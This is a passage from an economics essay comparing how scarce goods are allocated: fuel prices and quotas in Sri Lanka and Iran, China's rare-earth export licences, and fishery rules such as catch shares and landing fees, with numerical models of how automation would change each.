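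A subsidy on each litre gives the most to whoever burns the most. At 70 rupees a litre, 41 billion rupees would subsidise about 586 million litres of diesel, and the owner of a lorry that used 1,000 litres would gain 70,000 rupees. Divided equally among 22 million Sri Lankans, the same money would give each person about 1,900 rupees. This comparison overstates the inequality if the lorry owner passes on some of the benefit through cheaper deliveries. But a cash payment would also have left people with a reason to save diesel.

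Sri Lanka spent $4.49 billion on fuel imports in the first nine months of 2026, 51.5% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Sri Lanka's fuel import bill in first 9 months of 2026 jumps* (2026). President Anura Kumara Dissanayake reportedly asked the International Monetary Fund to relax its requirement that fuel prices cover costs. The Daily FT column opposed the request because it blamed the queues of 2022 on too much government control.

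### Iran's three prices

Iran entered the war with the kind of price schedule that Weitzman thought too complicated to run. It had issued fuel cards since 2007, and in December 2025 it introduced a third price for heavy users. Each month, most private motorists could buy 60 litres at 15,000 rials a litre and the next 100 at 30,000. Anything beyond that cost 50,000.

A driver who bought 200 litres paid 5.9 million rials, an average of 29,500 a litre. But buying one litre less would have saved that driver 50,000 rials, so the schedule gave heavy users a stronger reason to economize than a single price of 29,500 would have. A driver who used only 60 litres paid the lowest price for all of them.

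None of the three prices was close to the world price. At the open exchange rate, 50,000 rials was about 4 US cents, while crude oil alone cost around 40 cents a litre. Smugglers could make a large profit by taking fuel across the border, and Iranian officials have estimated that 20 million litres or more leave the country illegally every day. The quotas limited how much cheap petrol people could buy with each card, but they couldn't remove the profit from selling it abroad. But raising prices is politically dangerous. When the government did so without warning in November 2019, protests broke out and security forces killed hundreds of people.

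Simplified versions of the two countries' designs can be compared using the four drivers. In Iran's, each driver gets the first 10 litres free and pays a single price per litre for the rest. In Sri Lanka's, all fuel sells at a single price, but nobody may buy more than 24 litres. In each case, the price adjusts until the drivers use exactly 80 litres.

| Average squared gap from the ideal | Moderate inequality | Severe inequality |
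|---|---|---|
| Equal ration of 20 litres | 49 | 49 |
| Single price | 25 | 100 |
| 10 litres free, then a higher price | 22 | 125 |
| Single price with a limit of 24 litres | 15 | 33 |

Free litres help slightly when inequality is moderate. The poor driver with a low need gets 10 litres instead of 8, but those two litres come from the other three drivers, including the poor driver with a high need, who drops from 22 litres to 21. When inequality is severe, the rich keep buying as much as they like despite the higher price. Both poor drivers get only their free 10 litres, even though one of them needs 27.

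The limit works better because it applies to the rich as well. Capping their purchases at 24 litres lowers the market-clearing price from 10 to about 7, which lets the poor buy more. In both columns the limit does better than the price and the ration that Weitzman compared. It still gives too much fuel to a rich driver with little need, and the result depends on setting the limit sensibly. At 20 litres it would be the same as the equal ration, and at 37 it would have no effect.

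This example leaves out the cash value of the free litres, which is large for the poor. Iran's schedule is partly an income payment made in petrol, so judging it only by who gets the fuel is somewhat unfair. The comparison still matters for a society in which a few people own the machines, because charging heavy users more would hardly restrain owners who could afford any price, while a limit on each person would.

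### When every country subsidizes

Fuel subsidies can also raise prices for people in other countries. If two equal countries share 80 litres, and drivers in each want 60 − p litres at a price of p, the market clears at a price of 20, with 40 litres for each country. If the first government then pays 10 towards every litre its drivers buy, the world price rises to 25. Its drivers pay 15 and use 45 litres, while drivers in the second country pay 25 and use 35.

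If the second government matches the subsidy, the world price rises to 30. Drivers in each country pay 20 and use 40 litres, as before. The two governments together spend 800, all of which goes to the sellers. Each had a good reason to subsidise, because refusing would have left its drivers short of fuel.

A limit on use has the opposite effect abroad. If the first country limits its drivers to 30 litres, the world price falls to 10 and drivers in the second country use 50. Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in 2026. Pan reports that China, the world's largest importer of crude, sharply cut its imports and refinery output after the strait closed. This left more oil for other countries.

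The example exaggerates the effect of a small country's subsidy, since Sri Lanka uses far too little oil to move the world price much. The danger to small importers comes from richer countries, which can subsidize for longer. In its annual outlook in November, the IEA noted that households had faced higher prices and in some cases shortages, despite government efforts to shield them. It added that consumers were bearing more of the cost as the buffers that had cushioned the initial shock ran down.

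### What the comparison can settle

Comparing Sri Lanka with Iran can't settle whether prices or rations are better. Sri Lanka imports its oil and had to find dollars to pay for every cargo, while Iran produces its own and was at war. Iran had introduced its latest prices before the fighting began, so they weren't a response to the shortage. Average incomes also differ. So do the incentives to cheat, because petrol at 4 cents a litre in Iran is much more worth smuggling than petrol at 434 rupees a litre in Sri Lanka.

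There is clearer evidence that digital tools make rationing easier to administer. The United States printed paper coupons in 1974 but left them in storage. Sri Lanka ran a national quota for months using codes that drivers could carry on their phones. Automation could make such schemes even cheaper to run and adjust each person's quota to their circumstances. But Sri Lankans still paid for every litre, so the codes did not replace prices.

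To test Weitzman's condition, a government would need records of what people bought, matched to their incomes. Sri Lanka's codes and Iran's cards already record purchases, but under a quota everyone who reaches the limit looks the same, whether they wanted one more litre or fifty. The records would therefore have to cover purchases made before the shortage, or by drivers whom the quota did not restrict. If less than half of the variation in purchases remained among people with similar incomes, wealth would affect who got fuel more than need did, and an equal ration would do better.

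## Rare metals: what happens when governments decide who is supplied

China's government decides whether factories in other countries can buy several metals used in chips, motors and robots, whereas Sri Lanka's codes limited how much petrol its own drivers could buy. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, and since April 2025 its exporters have needed a licence to ship some of them abroad. Factories have run short even though there is plenty of ore in the ground.

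### Why "rare" metals are hard to get

The rare earths are 17 metallic elements, including neodymium, dysprosium and yttrium. New Space Economy's *Rare Earth Elements* (2026) calls the name misleading, because they aren't particularly scarce in the Earth's crust. Cerium is about as common as copper. But rich deposits are unusual, and the elements occur together and are so chemically alike that separating them can take hundreds of steps. China refined 91% of the world's rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and made 94% of the permanent magnets, according to IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

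Neodymium and praseodymium make the strong magnets in electric motors, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them from weakening when the motor gets hot. A humanoid robot needs a motor at almost every joint. Yttrium oxide lines the machines that etch chips with plasma, because particles from an unprotected part could fall on a chip and ruin it. Yttrium oxide also protects jet engine turbine blades from heat. Gallium goes into radio and power chips, germanium into infrared lenses and optical fibre, and indium into screens and the lasers that connect computers in data centres.

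Gallium, germanium and indium are by-product metals. Refiners get gallium mainly from aluminium ore, indium mainly from zinc ore, and germanium from zinc ore and coal ash. Suppose a zinc ore contains 100 grams of indium for every tonne of zinc, and the smelter recovers half of it. If zinc costs $3,000 a tonne and indium $300 a kilogram, the smelter earns $3,000 from the zinc and $15 from the indium. If the price of indium rises tenfold, the smelter earns $150 from it, and total revenue rises 4.5%, from $3,015 to $3,150. If mines produce 0.2% more in the first year for every 1% rise in revenue, the tenfold price increase adds only 0.9% to the supply of indium.

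The smelter could also install equipment to recover more of the indium it now throws away, and robots might do this quickly. Recovering 80 grams instead of 50 would raise supply by 60%. But even perfect recovery would only double the supply, and any further increase would require mining more zinc.

Some rare earths are in effect by-products of others. MP Materials operates Mountain Pass in California, the only working rare-earth mine in the United States, and plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, enough for 3.3 million robots if each contained 3 kilograms. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) estimates that the magnets would need less than 4,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, and that the expanded mine could supply over 6,500. The magnets would also need between 50 and 1,000 tonnes of metals such as dysprosium, of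 which the mine could supply less than 20. To get 1,000 tonnes from its own ore, the company would have to mine more than fifty times as much, and over 80% of the output would be lanthanum and cerium, which are worth much less.

### The quotas of 2010

In 2010 China, which produced nearly all the world's rare earths, cut its export quota by about 40%, to roughly 30,000 tonnes. That September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, and shipments to Japan stalled for weeks, although Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Outside China, the price of cerium oxide rose from about $4 a kilogram in 2009 to an average of about $100 in 2011. Dysprosium oxide rose from a little over $100 to more than $1,400.

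Users soon found ways to need less. Glass polishers recycled cerium powder they had been throwing away, oil refiners switched to catalysts with less lanthanum, and magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium. Smugglers took large amounts out of China, and some exporters made the metals into simple alloys that the quota didn't cover. By 2011 legal exporters weren't using up their quotas. The Australian company Lynas opened a mine at home and a refinery in Malaysia, with $250 million from a Japanese government agency, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. An American company, Molycorp, restarted Mountain Pass.

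The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization about China's export quotas in 2012. China replied that it was conserving an exhaustible resource. In 2014 the organization accepted that countries may conserve their minerals, but ruled against China because it found that the quotas served industrial policy instead. China could still have limited its mines' total output, which would have affected buyers at home and abroad alike. China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015.

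Prices had collapsed by then, so the ruling can't have been the main cause. Cerium oxide was cheaper in 2015 than it had been before the cut. Low prices helped users, but Molycorp went bankrupt that year and Mountain Pass closed. Investors learned that a mine built during a shortage could fail once the shortage ended.

### From quotas to licences

The 2010 quotas limited the total tonnage exported from China, and any foreign company that paid enough could buy it. The newer controls depend on who the buyer is. *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, issued by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) on 4 April, requires a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with their compounds and some magnets. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes the controls as one of China's responses to President Trump's tariffs. Some carmakers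 had to slow or stop production, according to the IEA.

Many magnet makers began replacing the restricted metals with holmium, another rare earth. The IEA reported that China announced controls on holmium and four other elements in October. According to CSET's translation of the rule, *MOFCOM Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), China also planned to require a licence for certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value.

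After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026, just before the suspension ran out, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension of China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States lasts until 27 January. American military users still can't buy these metals, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

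Neither pause affects the licences that China introduced in April 2025. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) confirms that they are still in force. In 2025 the White House said that China would issue general licences and that this meant the "de facto removal" of the April controls (Bermingham, *EU believes it's been left out*, 2025). Trade since then doesn't support that description.

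### Who gets a licence

The Chinese exporter applies to the ministry, but the foreign customer has to supply much of the evidence. Zhou (2026), writing for a law firm that helps European companies with these applications, lists end-use declarations and technical specifications among the documents. The official review can take up to 45 working days, according to Thomson Reuters. Exporters usually apply for an individual licence, but the ministry confirmed in December 2025 that some had also received general licences, without saying how many (MOFCOM, 2025).

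Table.Media's *Survey* (2025) reports that only 19 of the 141 applications by European companies in a survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China had succeeded by September 2025. Some of the other 122 may have been pending rather than refused. Porylo's *China Export Controls Concerning* describes a chamber survey in which 40% of respondents had waited longer than the official limit. The chamber also complained that the applications show Beijing exactly which foreign products depend on which Chinese materials, according to The Star's *Brussels must resist ‘passive’ role in US-China trade war, EU chamber urges* (2026).

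American buyers received 17 tonnes of yttrium from China between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tonnes in the eight months before the controls, according to CSIS. Japan at first kept its supply, but in January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. In the first nine months of the year, Japan received 18 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide, down from 887 a year earlier, according to *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026). Even licensed suppliers hesitated to ship because they feared the goods would end up with a restricted user.

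Europe did better than either. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Rare Earth Trade Report* (2026) shows that by September 2026 it was the largest destination for the controlled compounds and metals, although it received less than in most months before the controls. China's magnet exports had largely recovered. But on 24 July, the day after the European Union sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, China barred its exporters from selling goods with possible military uses to 14 European organizations. SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) lists the German arms maker Rheinmetall among them. The matching numbers suggest retaliation, though export controls normally target arms makers anyway.

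### What a licence is worth

If someone can buy a metal for $10 in China and sell it for $100 abroad, permission to export it is worth up to $90, less shipping. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) gives prices for 17 November 2026, collected by the investment firm Sprott. S&P Global's *NdPr oxide sales heard below support levels of $110/kg CIF North America* (2026) is a useful comparison because neodymium-praseodymium oxide isn't on the April list.

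| Oxide | Price outside China, $ per kg | Price in China, $ per kg | Gap, $ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium (North America, November) | 1,650 | 9 | 1,641 |
| Dysprosium (Europe, November) | 4,875 | about 223 | about 4,650 |
| Terbium (Europe, November) | 10,500 | 944 | 9,556 |
| Neodymium-praseodymium, no licence needed (North America, July) | 115 | 112 | 3 |

The $3 gap suggests that ordinary shipping costs explain almost none of the other gaps. A licence to export one tonne of dysprosium was therefore worth roughly $4.6 million. The dysprosium gap had grown since 30 June, when S&P's price agency put the metal at $2,100 in North America and $220 in China (S&P Global).

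These figures could be wrong in either direction. A thousand such licences would not be worth $4.6 billion, because the extra metal would bring down the price abroad. Few sales take place, and one trader told S&P Global that he couldn't find any terbium to buy, "so any price is almost a nonsense". But a factory with no supplier may lose far more than the difference between the Chinese and European prices. If an electric car contains 100 grams of dysprosium, the metal costs $22 at the Chinese price and $488 at the European one. A carmaker would much rather pay $488 than leave the car unfinished.

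Chinese officials decide who gets the licences, so most of this value goes to exporters, traders or customers, depending on their contracts. The government could collect most of it in cash by auctioning the licences. Deciding who gets them also gives the government something to bargain with. In October 2026, the ministry's spokesman said China was ready to keep helping with licences for Europe and hoped Europe would reciprocate on Chinese companies' licence cases, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

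### Price floors and stockpiles

The United States designed its response to prevent another Molycorp. In July 2025 the Department of Defense agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, lend it $150 million for 12 years and guarantee it $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. Kannan and colleagues report that the department will also buy 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year for ten years, the planned output of a new factory. In return, it can own up to 15% of the company and gets a share of yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation: the first $30 million above $140 million, and half of anything above $170 million. If those earnings reach $200 million, the department gets $45 million.

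The guarantee pays the difference when the metal sells for less than $110. In 2024 the company's average price was $51, so the government would have owed it $59 a kilogram. By the summer of 2026, market prices had risen to around $110 to $120. The company recorded only $8.1 million in price protection for the third quarter, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?*

A price floor can weaken a seller's reason to bargain. If the government makes up the difference between the actual sale price and a $110 floor, the producer gets $110 whether its customer pays $100 or $60. MP's contract requires reasonable efforts to get a good price, but traders told S&P Global in August that some producers were selling below the support level. A mine with no guarantee has to compete with those sales. Kannan and colleagues call a floor for a single company an entry barrier, though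 they consider MP's deal rational because no other American mine operates on a similar scale.

Other governments and companies have made similar arrangements. By late October 2026, Lynas had minimum prices for more than half of its output, including a deal with a venture backed by the Japanese government. The United States has also promised to buy oxides from Lynas at a floor of $110. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in American commitments to rare-earth projects, mostly loans and investments, and another $2 billion for the national defence stockpile. A second stockpile, Project Vault, is meant to protect the wider economy.

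So far these measures have done little for the metals in shortest supply. The $110 floor covers neodymium and praseodymium, which several countries already produce. Lynas has separated dysprosium in Malaysia since 2025, but it doesn't plan to produce yttrium there until 2028, according to 王. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026.

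### Security against hoarding, lobbying and leverage

Governments have a good reason to interfere with prices here. Suppose metal from a refinery outside China costs $100 million a year more than Chinese metal, and each year there is a 10% chance of a cut-off that would cost the refinery's 50 potential customers $3 billion in total. On average the refinery would save them $300 million a year, three times its extra cost. But each customer would save only $6 million and would prefer the other 49 to pay. The refinery could charge very high prices during a cut-off, but it might go bankrupt waiting for one, or China might lift the controls soon after it opened. A price floor or a stockpile can solve this problem if officials judge the risk about right.

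Export licences can also serve security aims by keeping metal from hostile armies, since a price doesn't show an exporter where the metal will end up. China isn't the only country to restrict exports for this reason. European Chamber (2026) says the United States turned export controls into a tool of trade policy before China did. But the yttrium licences also left companies short of metal. Two North American coating companies told Reuters in February 2026 that they had paused some production for lack of yttrium, and one had stopped serving small and overseas customers to supply engine makers.

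Uncertainty about licences also leads to hoarding. Before the controls, manufacturers typically held enough stock for six to eight weeks, according to S&P Global's *New Platts rare earth assessments reveal security-of-supply premiums in North America* (2026). If manufacturers using 10 tonnes of a metal a week decided to raise their stocks from seven weeks' supply to 26, they would need an extra 190 tonnes. To build up that stock over half a year, they would try to buy 17.3 tonnes a week, 73% more than they use. This is sensible for each buyer, but it worsens the shortage for everyone else even if China exports as much as before. One trader told S&P Global he was buying whatever he was offered.

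Companies also use time and influence to get licences. According to a Reuters report that 王 cites, one large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it couldn't get Chinese rare earths, and the White House took up the problem with Beijing. Japanese officials then asked American companies to lobby Washington to press Beijing for more supplies. Like queuing for petrol, this effort may change who gets the metal but doesn't increase the amount available.

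Export controls harm importers most by giving the exporting government leverage over them, which may be the whole purpose of the controls. CSIS argues that the threat of losing rare earths has repeatedly held the United States back from using its own tariffs and export controls. It also says China's controls have backfired by encouraging other countries to build rival supply chains. Both could be true, because China has the leverage now and most of the rival refineries are years away.

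### What cheap machine labour would change

Machines that could build and run refineries would remove much of China's advantage. MP Materials estimated its production costs at $50 to $60 a kilogram in 2025 and hoped to reach $40. China has restricted its rare-earth experts from working on foreign projects, but that restriction would matter much less if AI systems had the same skills. If robots elsewhere could refine dysprosium for $100 a kilogram more than Chinese plants, a licence couldn't be worth much more than $100 a kilogram for long. Today's scarcity partly resembles that of Menger's Carpathian timber, which cost money because a few landholders controlled access to it.

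The refineries would still need suitable ore. Nearly all the clay mines that supply dysprosium and terbium are in China and Myanmar, according to Kannan and colleagues, though CSIS reports large deposits in Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Robots could open mines there sooner, but they couldn't increase the amount of dysprosium in the rock at Mountain Pass or of indium in zinc ore.

AI could process a licence application in seconds, but this wouldn't help if officials wanted the applicant to wait. It could also make controls stricter by doing the work that now makes a 0.1% rule hard to enforce, such as tracing a few grams of Chinese metal through a foreign factory. Hoarding would become less attractive if new refineries took weeks to build instead of years. Lobbying would continue as long as officials were allocating something valuable.

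Full automation would also make a loss of supply more damaging. A country that loses access to magnets today makes fewer cars and missiles. If robots did all the work, it would also struggle to replace its workforce, including the robots it needed to mine and refine its own metals. Governments would then have even more reason to keep stockpiles and to fear a supplier's threat to withhold licences.

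## Fisheries: what protects a shared stock when fishing becomes cheap

China can keep its metals from foreign factories because exporters need a licence, but many fisheries have had open access, so anyone with a boat could take as much as they liked. Under open access, better machines can leave people with fewer fish.

### Why cheaper boats can mean smaller catches

The economist H. Scott Gordon explained in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) why fishers on rich fishing grounds often stayed poor. The biologist Milner Schaefer published a simple model of how fish populations grow the same year, and economists usually combine it with Gordon's analysis.

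Suppose a bay can hold at most 1,000 tonnes of fish. If it now holds X tonnes, the stock grows each year by

0.5 × X × (1 − X/1,000).

A small stock grows slowly because few fish are breeding, and a stock that fills the bay doesn't grow at all because there is no spare food. The stock grows fastest at 500 tonnes, when it adds 125 tonnes a year.

Each boat catches 1% of the stock in a year, a fraction that economists call catchability. Fish sell for 1 a tonne and a boat costs 5 a year to run. With 800 tonnes in the bay, a boat catches 8 tonnes and makes a profit of 3, so more boats arrive and the stock falls. They stop arriving when a boat only just covers its cost:

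price × catchability × X = cost, so X = cost/(price × catchability).

With these numbers, X is 5/0.01, or 500 tonnes. The bay then supports 25 boats, which together catch the 125 tonnes of yearly growth.

If robots cut the cost of a boat from 5 to 1, each boat makes a profit of 4 with the stock at 500 tonnes, so more boats enter until the stock falls to 100 tonnes. The stock then grows by only 45 tonnes a year, and 45 boats share the catch, which is nearly twice as many boats as before catching little more than a third as much fish.

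The disaster would be hard to recognize at first. If all 45 boats started work while the bay still held 500 tonnes, they would land fish at a rate of 225 tonnes a year, and people might well conclude that automation had made fish abundant.

A market price doesn't prevent overfishing. When chairs run short, their price rises and factories make more of them. But if the price of fish doubles to 2, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 50 and the yearly catch from 45 tonnes to less than 24. Buyers pay for landed fish, and boats pay for fuel and repairs, but under open access nobody pays for taking a fish out of the water, even though it would have grown and bred there. Boats therefore treat a live fish's shadow price, the value of leaving it in the water, as zero.

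A single owner of the bay would take it into account. At a cost of 5, the owner's yearly profit is 0.5 × (X − 500) × (1 − X/1,000). This is zero when the stock is 500 or 1,000 tonnes and highest halfway between, at 750. At a cost of 1, profit is zero at 100 and 1,000 tonnes and highest at 550.

| | Stock, tonnes | Boats | Yearly catch, tonnes | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, boat costs 5 | 500 | 25 | 125 | 0 |
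| Open access, boat costs 1 | 100 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Single owner, boat costs 5 | 750 | 12.5 | 93.75 | 31.25 |
| Single owner, boat costs 1 | 550 | 22.5 | 123.75 | 101.25 |

Cheaper boats raise the owner's catch by about a third and cut the open-access catch by nearly two-thirds. So the damage comes from free entry, and cheaper boats make it worse. While boats are expensive, open access gives people more fish than the owner would, which may be why many fisheries lasted for centuries without limits on fishing.

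The owner in this example ignores interest. Manuel Barange of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compared fish stocks to a bank account when he told UN News (2025) that "we are extracting more than the interest the bank gives us". A profit-seeking owner would compare the fish with a real bank account, much as Hotelling's oil owners do with their oil, and might earn more by selling fish and depositing the money. If fishing cost nothing and interest were 10%, the most profitable stock would be 400 tonnes. At 50% interest, the owner would make the most money by selling every fish in the bay and investing the proceeds. A species that grows a tenth as fast would be worth wiping out at only 5%. If an automated boom raised interest rates, private ownership might therefore not protect slow-growing fish, and the bay would need a legal limit as well.

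### A century of better boats

Palomares and Pauly (2019), in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power*, combined more than 50 estimates and found that equipment such as echo-sounders and satellite navigation raises a boat's catching power by about 2% a year. At that rate, catching power doubles in 35 years. In the bay, that doubling has the same effect on the stock as halving the cost of a boat.

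British trawling shows where this can lead. Landings in England and Wales per unit of the fleet's fishing power fell by 94% in the 118 years after 1889, when most of the boats still had sails (Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts 2010). This is partly because British boats lost access to distant waters in the 1970s and quotas now limit what they may land, but much of the fall came before there were any quotas.

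FAO counts a stock as overfished if it is below 80% of the level that gives the largest lasting catch, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3*. In the bay, that threshold is 400 tonnes, and under open access the stock falls below it once a boat costs less than 4. In its June 2026 report, FAO classed 62.4% of stocks worldwide as sustainable, down from 64.5% two years earlier, according to the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC, 2026), which certifies fisheries. The other 37.6% were overfished. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) calls the sustainable share a new low.

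The change over two years is less reliable than the level because the report uses new methods and covers more stocks. MSC's *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026) attributes part of the fall to methodology. The percentage also counts every stock equally, regardless of size. Measured by weight, 72.6% of the fish landed in 2023 came from sustainable stocks, according to Farming News' *FAO*. Big fisheries tend to be in better shape, and governments watch them most closely.

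### A total limit and the race to fill it

A limit on the total catch protects a shared stock, but unless the catch is divided among the boats, they race to take it before the limit is reached. In the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut fleet caught its yearly limit in two or three openings of about 24 hours each. Boats went out in dangerous weather, and most of the fish had to be frozen because it all arrived at once.

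Racing also wastes the gain from having a limit. In the bay, 22.5 cheap boats could catch the owner's 123.75 tonnes and leave a profit of 101.25. If anyone may take part, people will keep adding boats and bigger engines until the profit is gone, just as drivers queued for cheap petrol until much of the saving was gone. Full automation would remove the best-known harm of racing, which is crew deaths. But a large robot fleet might take a year's catch in an afternoon and then sit idle until the next season, leaving the metal in it unused.

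Catch shares are meant to stop the race. Each holder has a right to a fixed fraction of the total catch. Someone with 2% of the bay's limit can catch about 2.5 tonnes at any time of year, so they have no reason to hurry. Holders can often sell the right to somebody with a cheaper boat. At a stock of 550 tonnes, it costs 0.18 to catch a tonne that sells for 1, so the right to catch one tonne is worth 0.82.

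In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Costello, Gaines and Lynham examined 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had adopted tradable catch shares by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its previous maximum. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely as the rest to have collapsed. The researchers estimated that if every fishery had adopted catch shares from 1970, about 9% would have collapsed by 2003 instead of 27%.

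The comparison has some weaknesses. A catch can fall because people no longer want the fish or because officials have tightened the limit, so a small catch doesn't always mean a small stock. Governments may also have chosen catch shares for fisheries that were already well run. The study compared similar fisheries and followed the same ones over time, which should reduce this bias but can't remove all of it. Most importantly, catch shares come with a total limit, which many of the other fisheries lacked, so the study can't separate the effect of the shares from that of the limit.

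Essington (2010) found that after 15 North American fisheries adopted catch shares, their stocks and catches varied less from year to year, but average levels changed little. Iceland's history also suggests that the limit on the total catch matters most for the fish. Its cod boats had individual quotas from 1984, but the stock kept shrinking until the mid-1990s, when the government began tying the total catch to a fixed fraction of the fish in the sea.

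The evidence on racing is stronger. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) matched each of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how landings were spread over the year before and after the change. Catch shares lengthened the season on average, but a longer season doesn't prove that the stock is healthier. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because owners who no longer have to race in a catch-share fishery can send their boats to the matched fishery and make it more crowded.

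### Charging for each tonne

A government could charge boats for every tonne they land instead of issuing rights. At a fee of 0.82, a boat keeps 0.18 per tonne and breaks even when it catches 5.5 tonnes, which happens at a stock of 550. The fee produces the same catch the single owner would choose, and it collects the whole 101.25, which the government could share out as a resource dividend.

Martin Weitzman, whose model compared prices with rations, showed in *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks* (2002) that a fee on each tonne landed can work better than a catch limit when the number of fish is unknown. Suppose officials want to leave 550 tonnes of fish in a bay at the end of the season, and the bay starts with either 600 or 750. If they plan for the average of 675 and allow a catch of 125, the bay ends up with 475 tonnes in the bad year and 625 in the good one. With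 the right fee, boats stop fishing at 550 tonnes in either year, because the remaining fish are too hard to find to be worth catching once the fee is paid. The boats catch 50 tonnes in the bad year and 200 in the good one, and officials don't need to know which it is.

This depends on fish becoming harder to catch as their numbers fall. But mackerel swim in dense schools, and a fleet with good sonar can find the last school almost as easily as the first. Newfoundland's cod also crowded together as the stock collapsed, so trawlers kept making good catches until shortly before Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

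Automation also makes fees harder to set, because officials have to know what fishing costs. If better robots halve the cost of a boat from 1 to 0.5 and the fee stays at 0.82, boats will keep fishing until the stock has halved to 275 tonnes. Small errors in the fee also have larger effects as costs fall. When a boat costs 0.1, the right fee is 0.98. At a fee of 0.96 the stock falls to 250 tonnes, and at 0.99 nobody fishes. An ordinary change in the price of fish would do as much damage. A catch limit of 124 tonnes does not change when boats become cheaper, so in a fully automated fishery it is probably safer to fix the catch and let the price of the right to fish adjust.

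### Drawing lots for fishing spots

Managing a shared fishery doesn't always require a price or a government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that managed shared resources themselves. One was Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers used to quarrel over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s their cooperative began listing all the fishing spots, spaced far enough apart that one net didn't block the next. Every September the fishers drew lots for a starting spot. They then moved one spot east each day until January, and one spot west each day until May, so everyone got a turn at the good spots.

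The system needed hardly any policing, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there and would notice anyone who had taken it. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, a say for the people who had to follow them, and penalties that started small. She also described failures. In Bodrum, further along the Turkish coast, bigger boats and newcomers arrived faster than the local fishers could agree on rules.

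Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011) studied 130 fisheries that communities managed jointly with governments, and found that strong local leadership was the best predictor of success. But the well-led communities may also have had fisheries that were easier to manage.

Alanya is encouraging for people who want to do without money, because its fishers shared out scarce fishing places by lottery and rotation. But they set no limit on the total catch. If each of them had bought a robot that caught ten times as much, the rota would still have been fair, but the fish would have disappeared. Robots might also weaken the social pressure to follow the rules, because a machine's owner may live far away and never meet the other fishers. But cheap cameras and trackers would let a village watch a much larger stretch of sea.

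### Iceland's argument about the rent

Catch shares make a fishery valuable, so people argue about who should get the value. In the 1980s Iceland gave its cod quotas to boat owners for free, based on each boat's recent catch, and in 1990 it made them fully tradable. By law, the fish are the common property of the nation and quotas create no ownership of them. But holders can sell or lease their quotas, and some families became very rich by selling quotas the state had given them.

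Two fishermen who couldn't get a quota of their own deliberately fished without one, and Icelandic courts convicted them. They complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in 2007 that Iceland had discriminated against them. The Committee reasoned that the quota system, though reasonable as a temporary measure, had turned public property into the private property of those who first received quotas.

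Supporters of the system reply that it rescued an industry that was losing money, and that most current holders bought their quotas. Taxing away the quotas' value now would take money from these buyers, while the families who sold would keep theirs. This is a good argument against sudden changes, but a weaker one against taxing future increases in value, which nobody has earned yet.

Iceland charges a fishing fee of about a third of estimated profit. The estimate is disputed because many companies sell fish to their own processing plants and can set a low price. In July 2025 parliament voted to base the estimate on market prices, which was expected to raise the fee substantially. The opposition had prolonged the debate until the speaker ended it with a power last used in 1959.

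Automation would put more money at stake in disputes like this. In the bay, the owner's profit rises from 31.25 to 101.25 when boats become cheaper. With a fee of one third of the profit, the public's share rises from about 10 to 34, and the quota holders' share rises from about 21 to 68. The limit protects the fish equally well whoever gets the money, so how to divide it is a question of fairness rather than biology.

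### Mackerel without an agreement

Iceland can pass a law for its own waters, but no government can set a limit for everyone who catches mackerel in the north-east Atlantic. The fish swim between the waters of Norway, Iceland, the United Kingdom, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and the European Union, and Russian boats catch them in international waters.

The dispute grew when the fish moved north-west. Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). Countries with a long history of catching mackerel want to base shares on past catches, while a country where the fish have recently arrived would rather base them on where the fish are now. Norway, the EU and the Faroe Islands had a three-way agreement from 2014 to 2020, but most governments have set their own quotas since then, according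 to Fiskeridirektoratet's *Regulering av fisket etter makrell i 2026* (2025). ICES found that catches had exceeded scientific advice by an average of 39% since 2010.

| Year | Advised maximum, tonnes | Sum of quotas, tonnes | Catch, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
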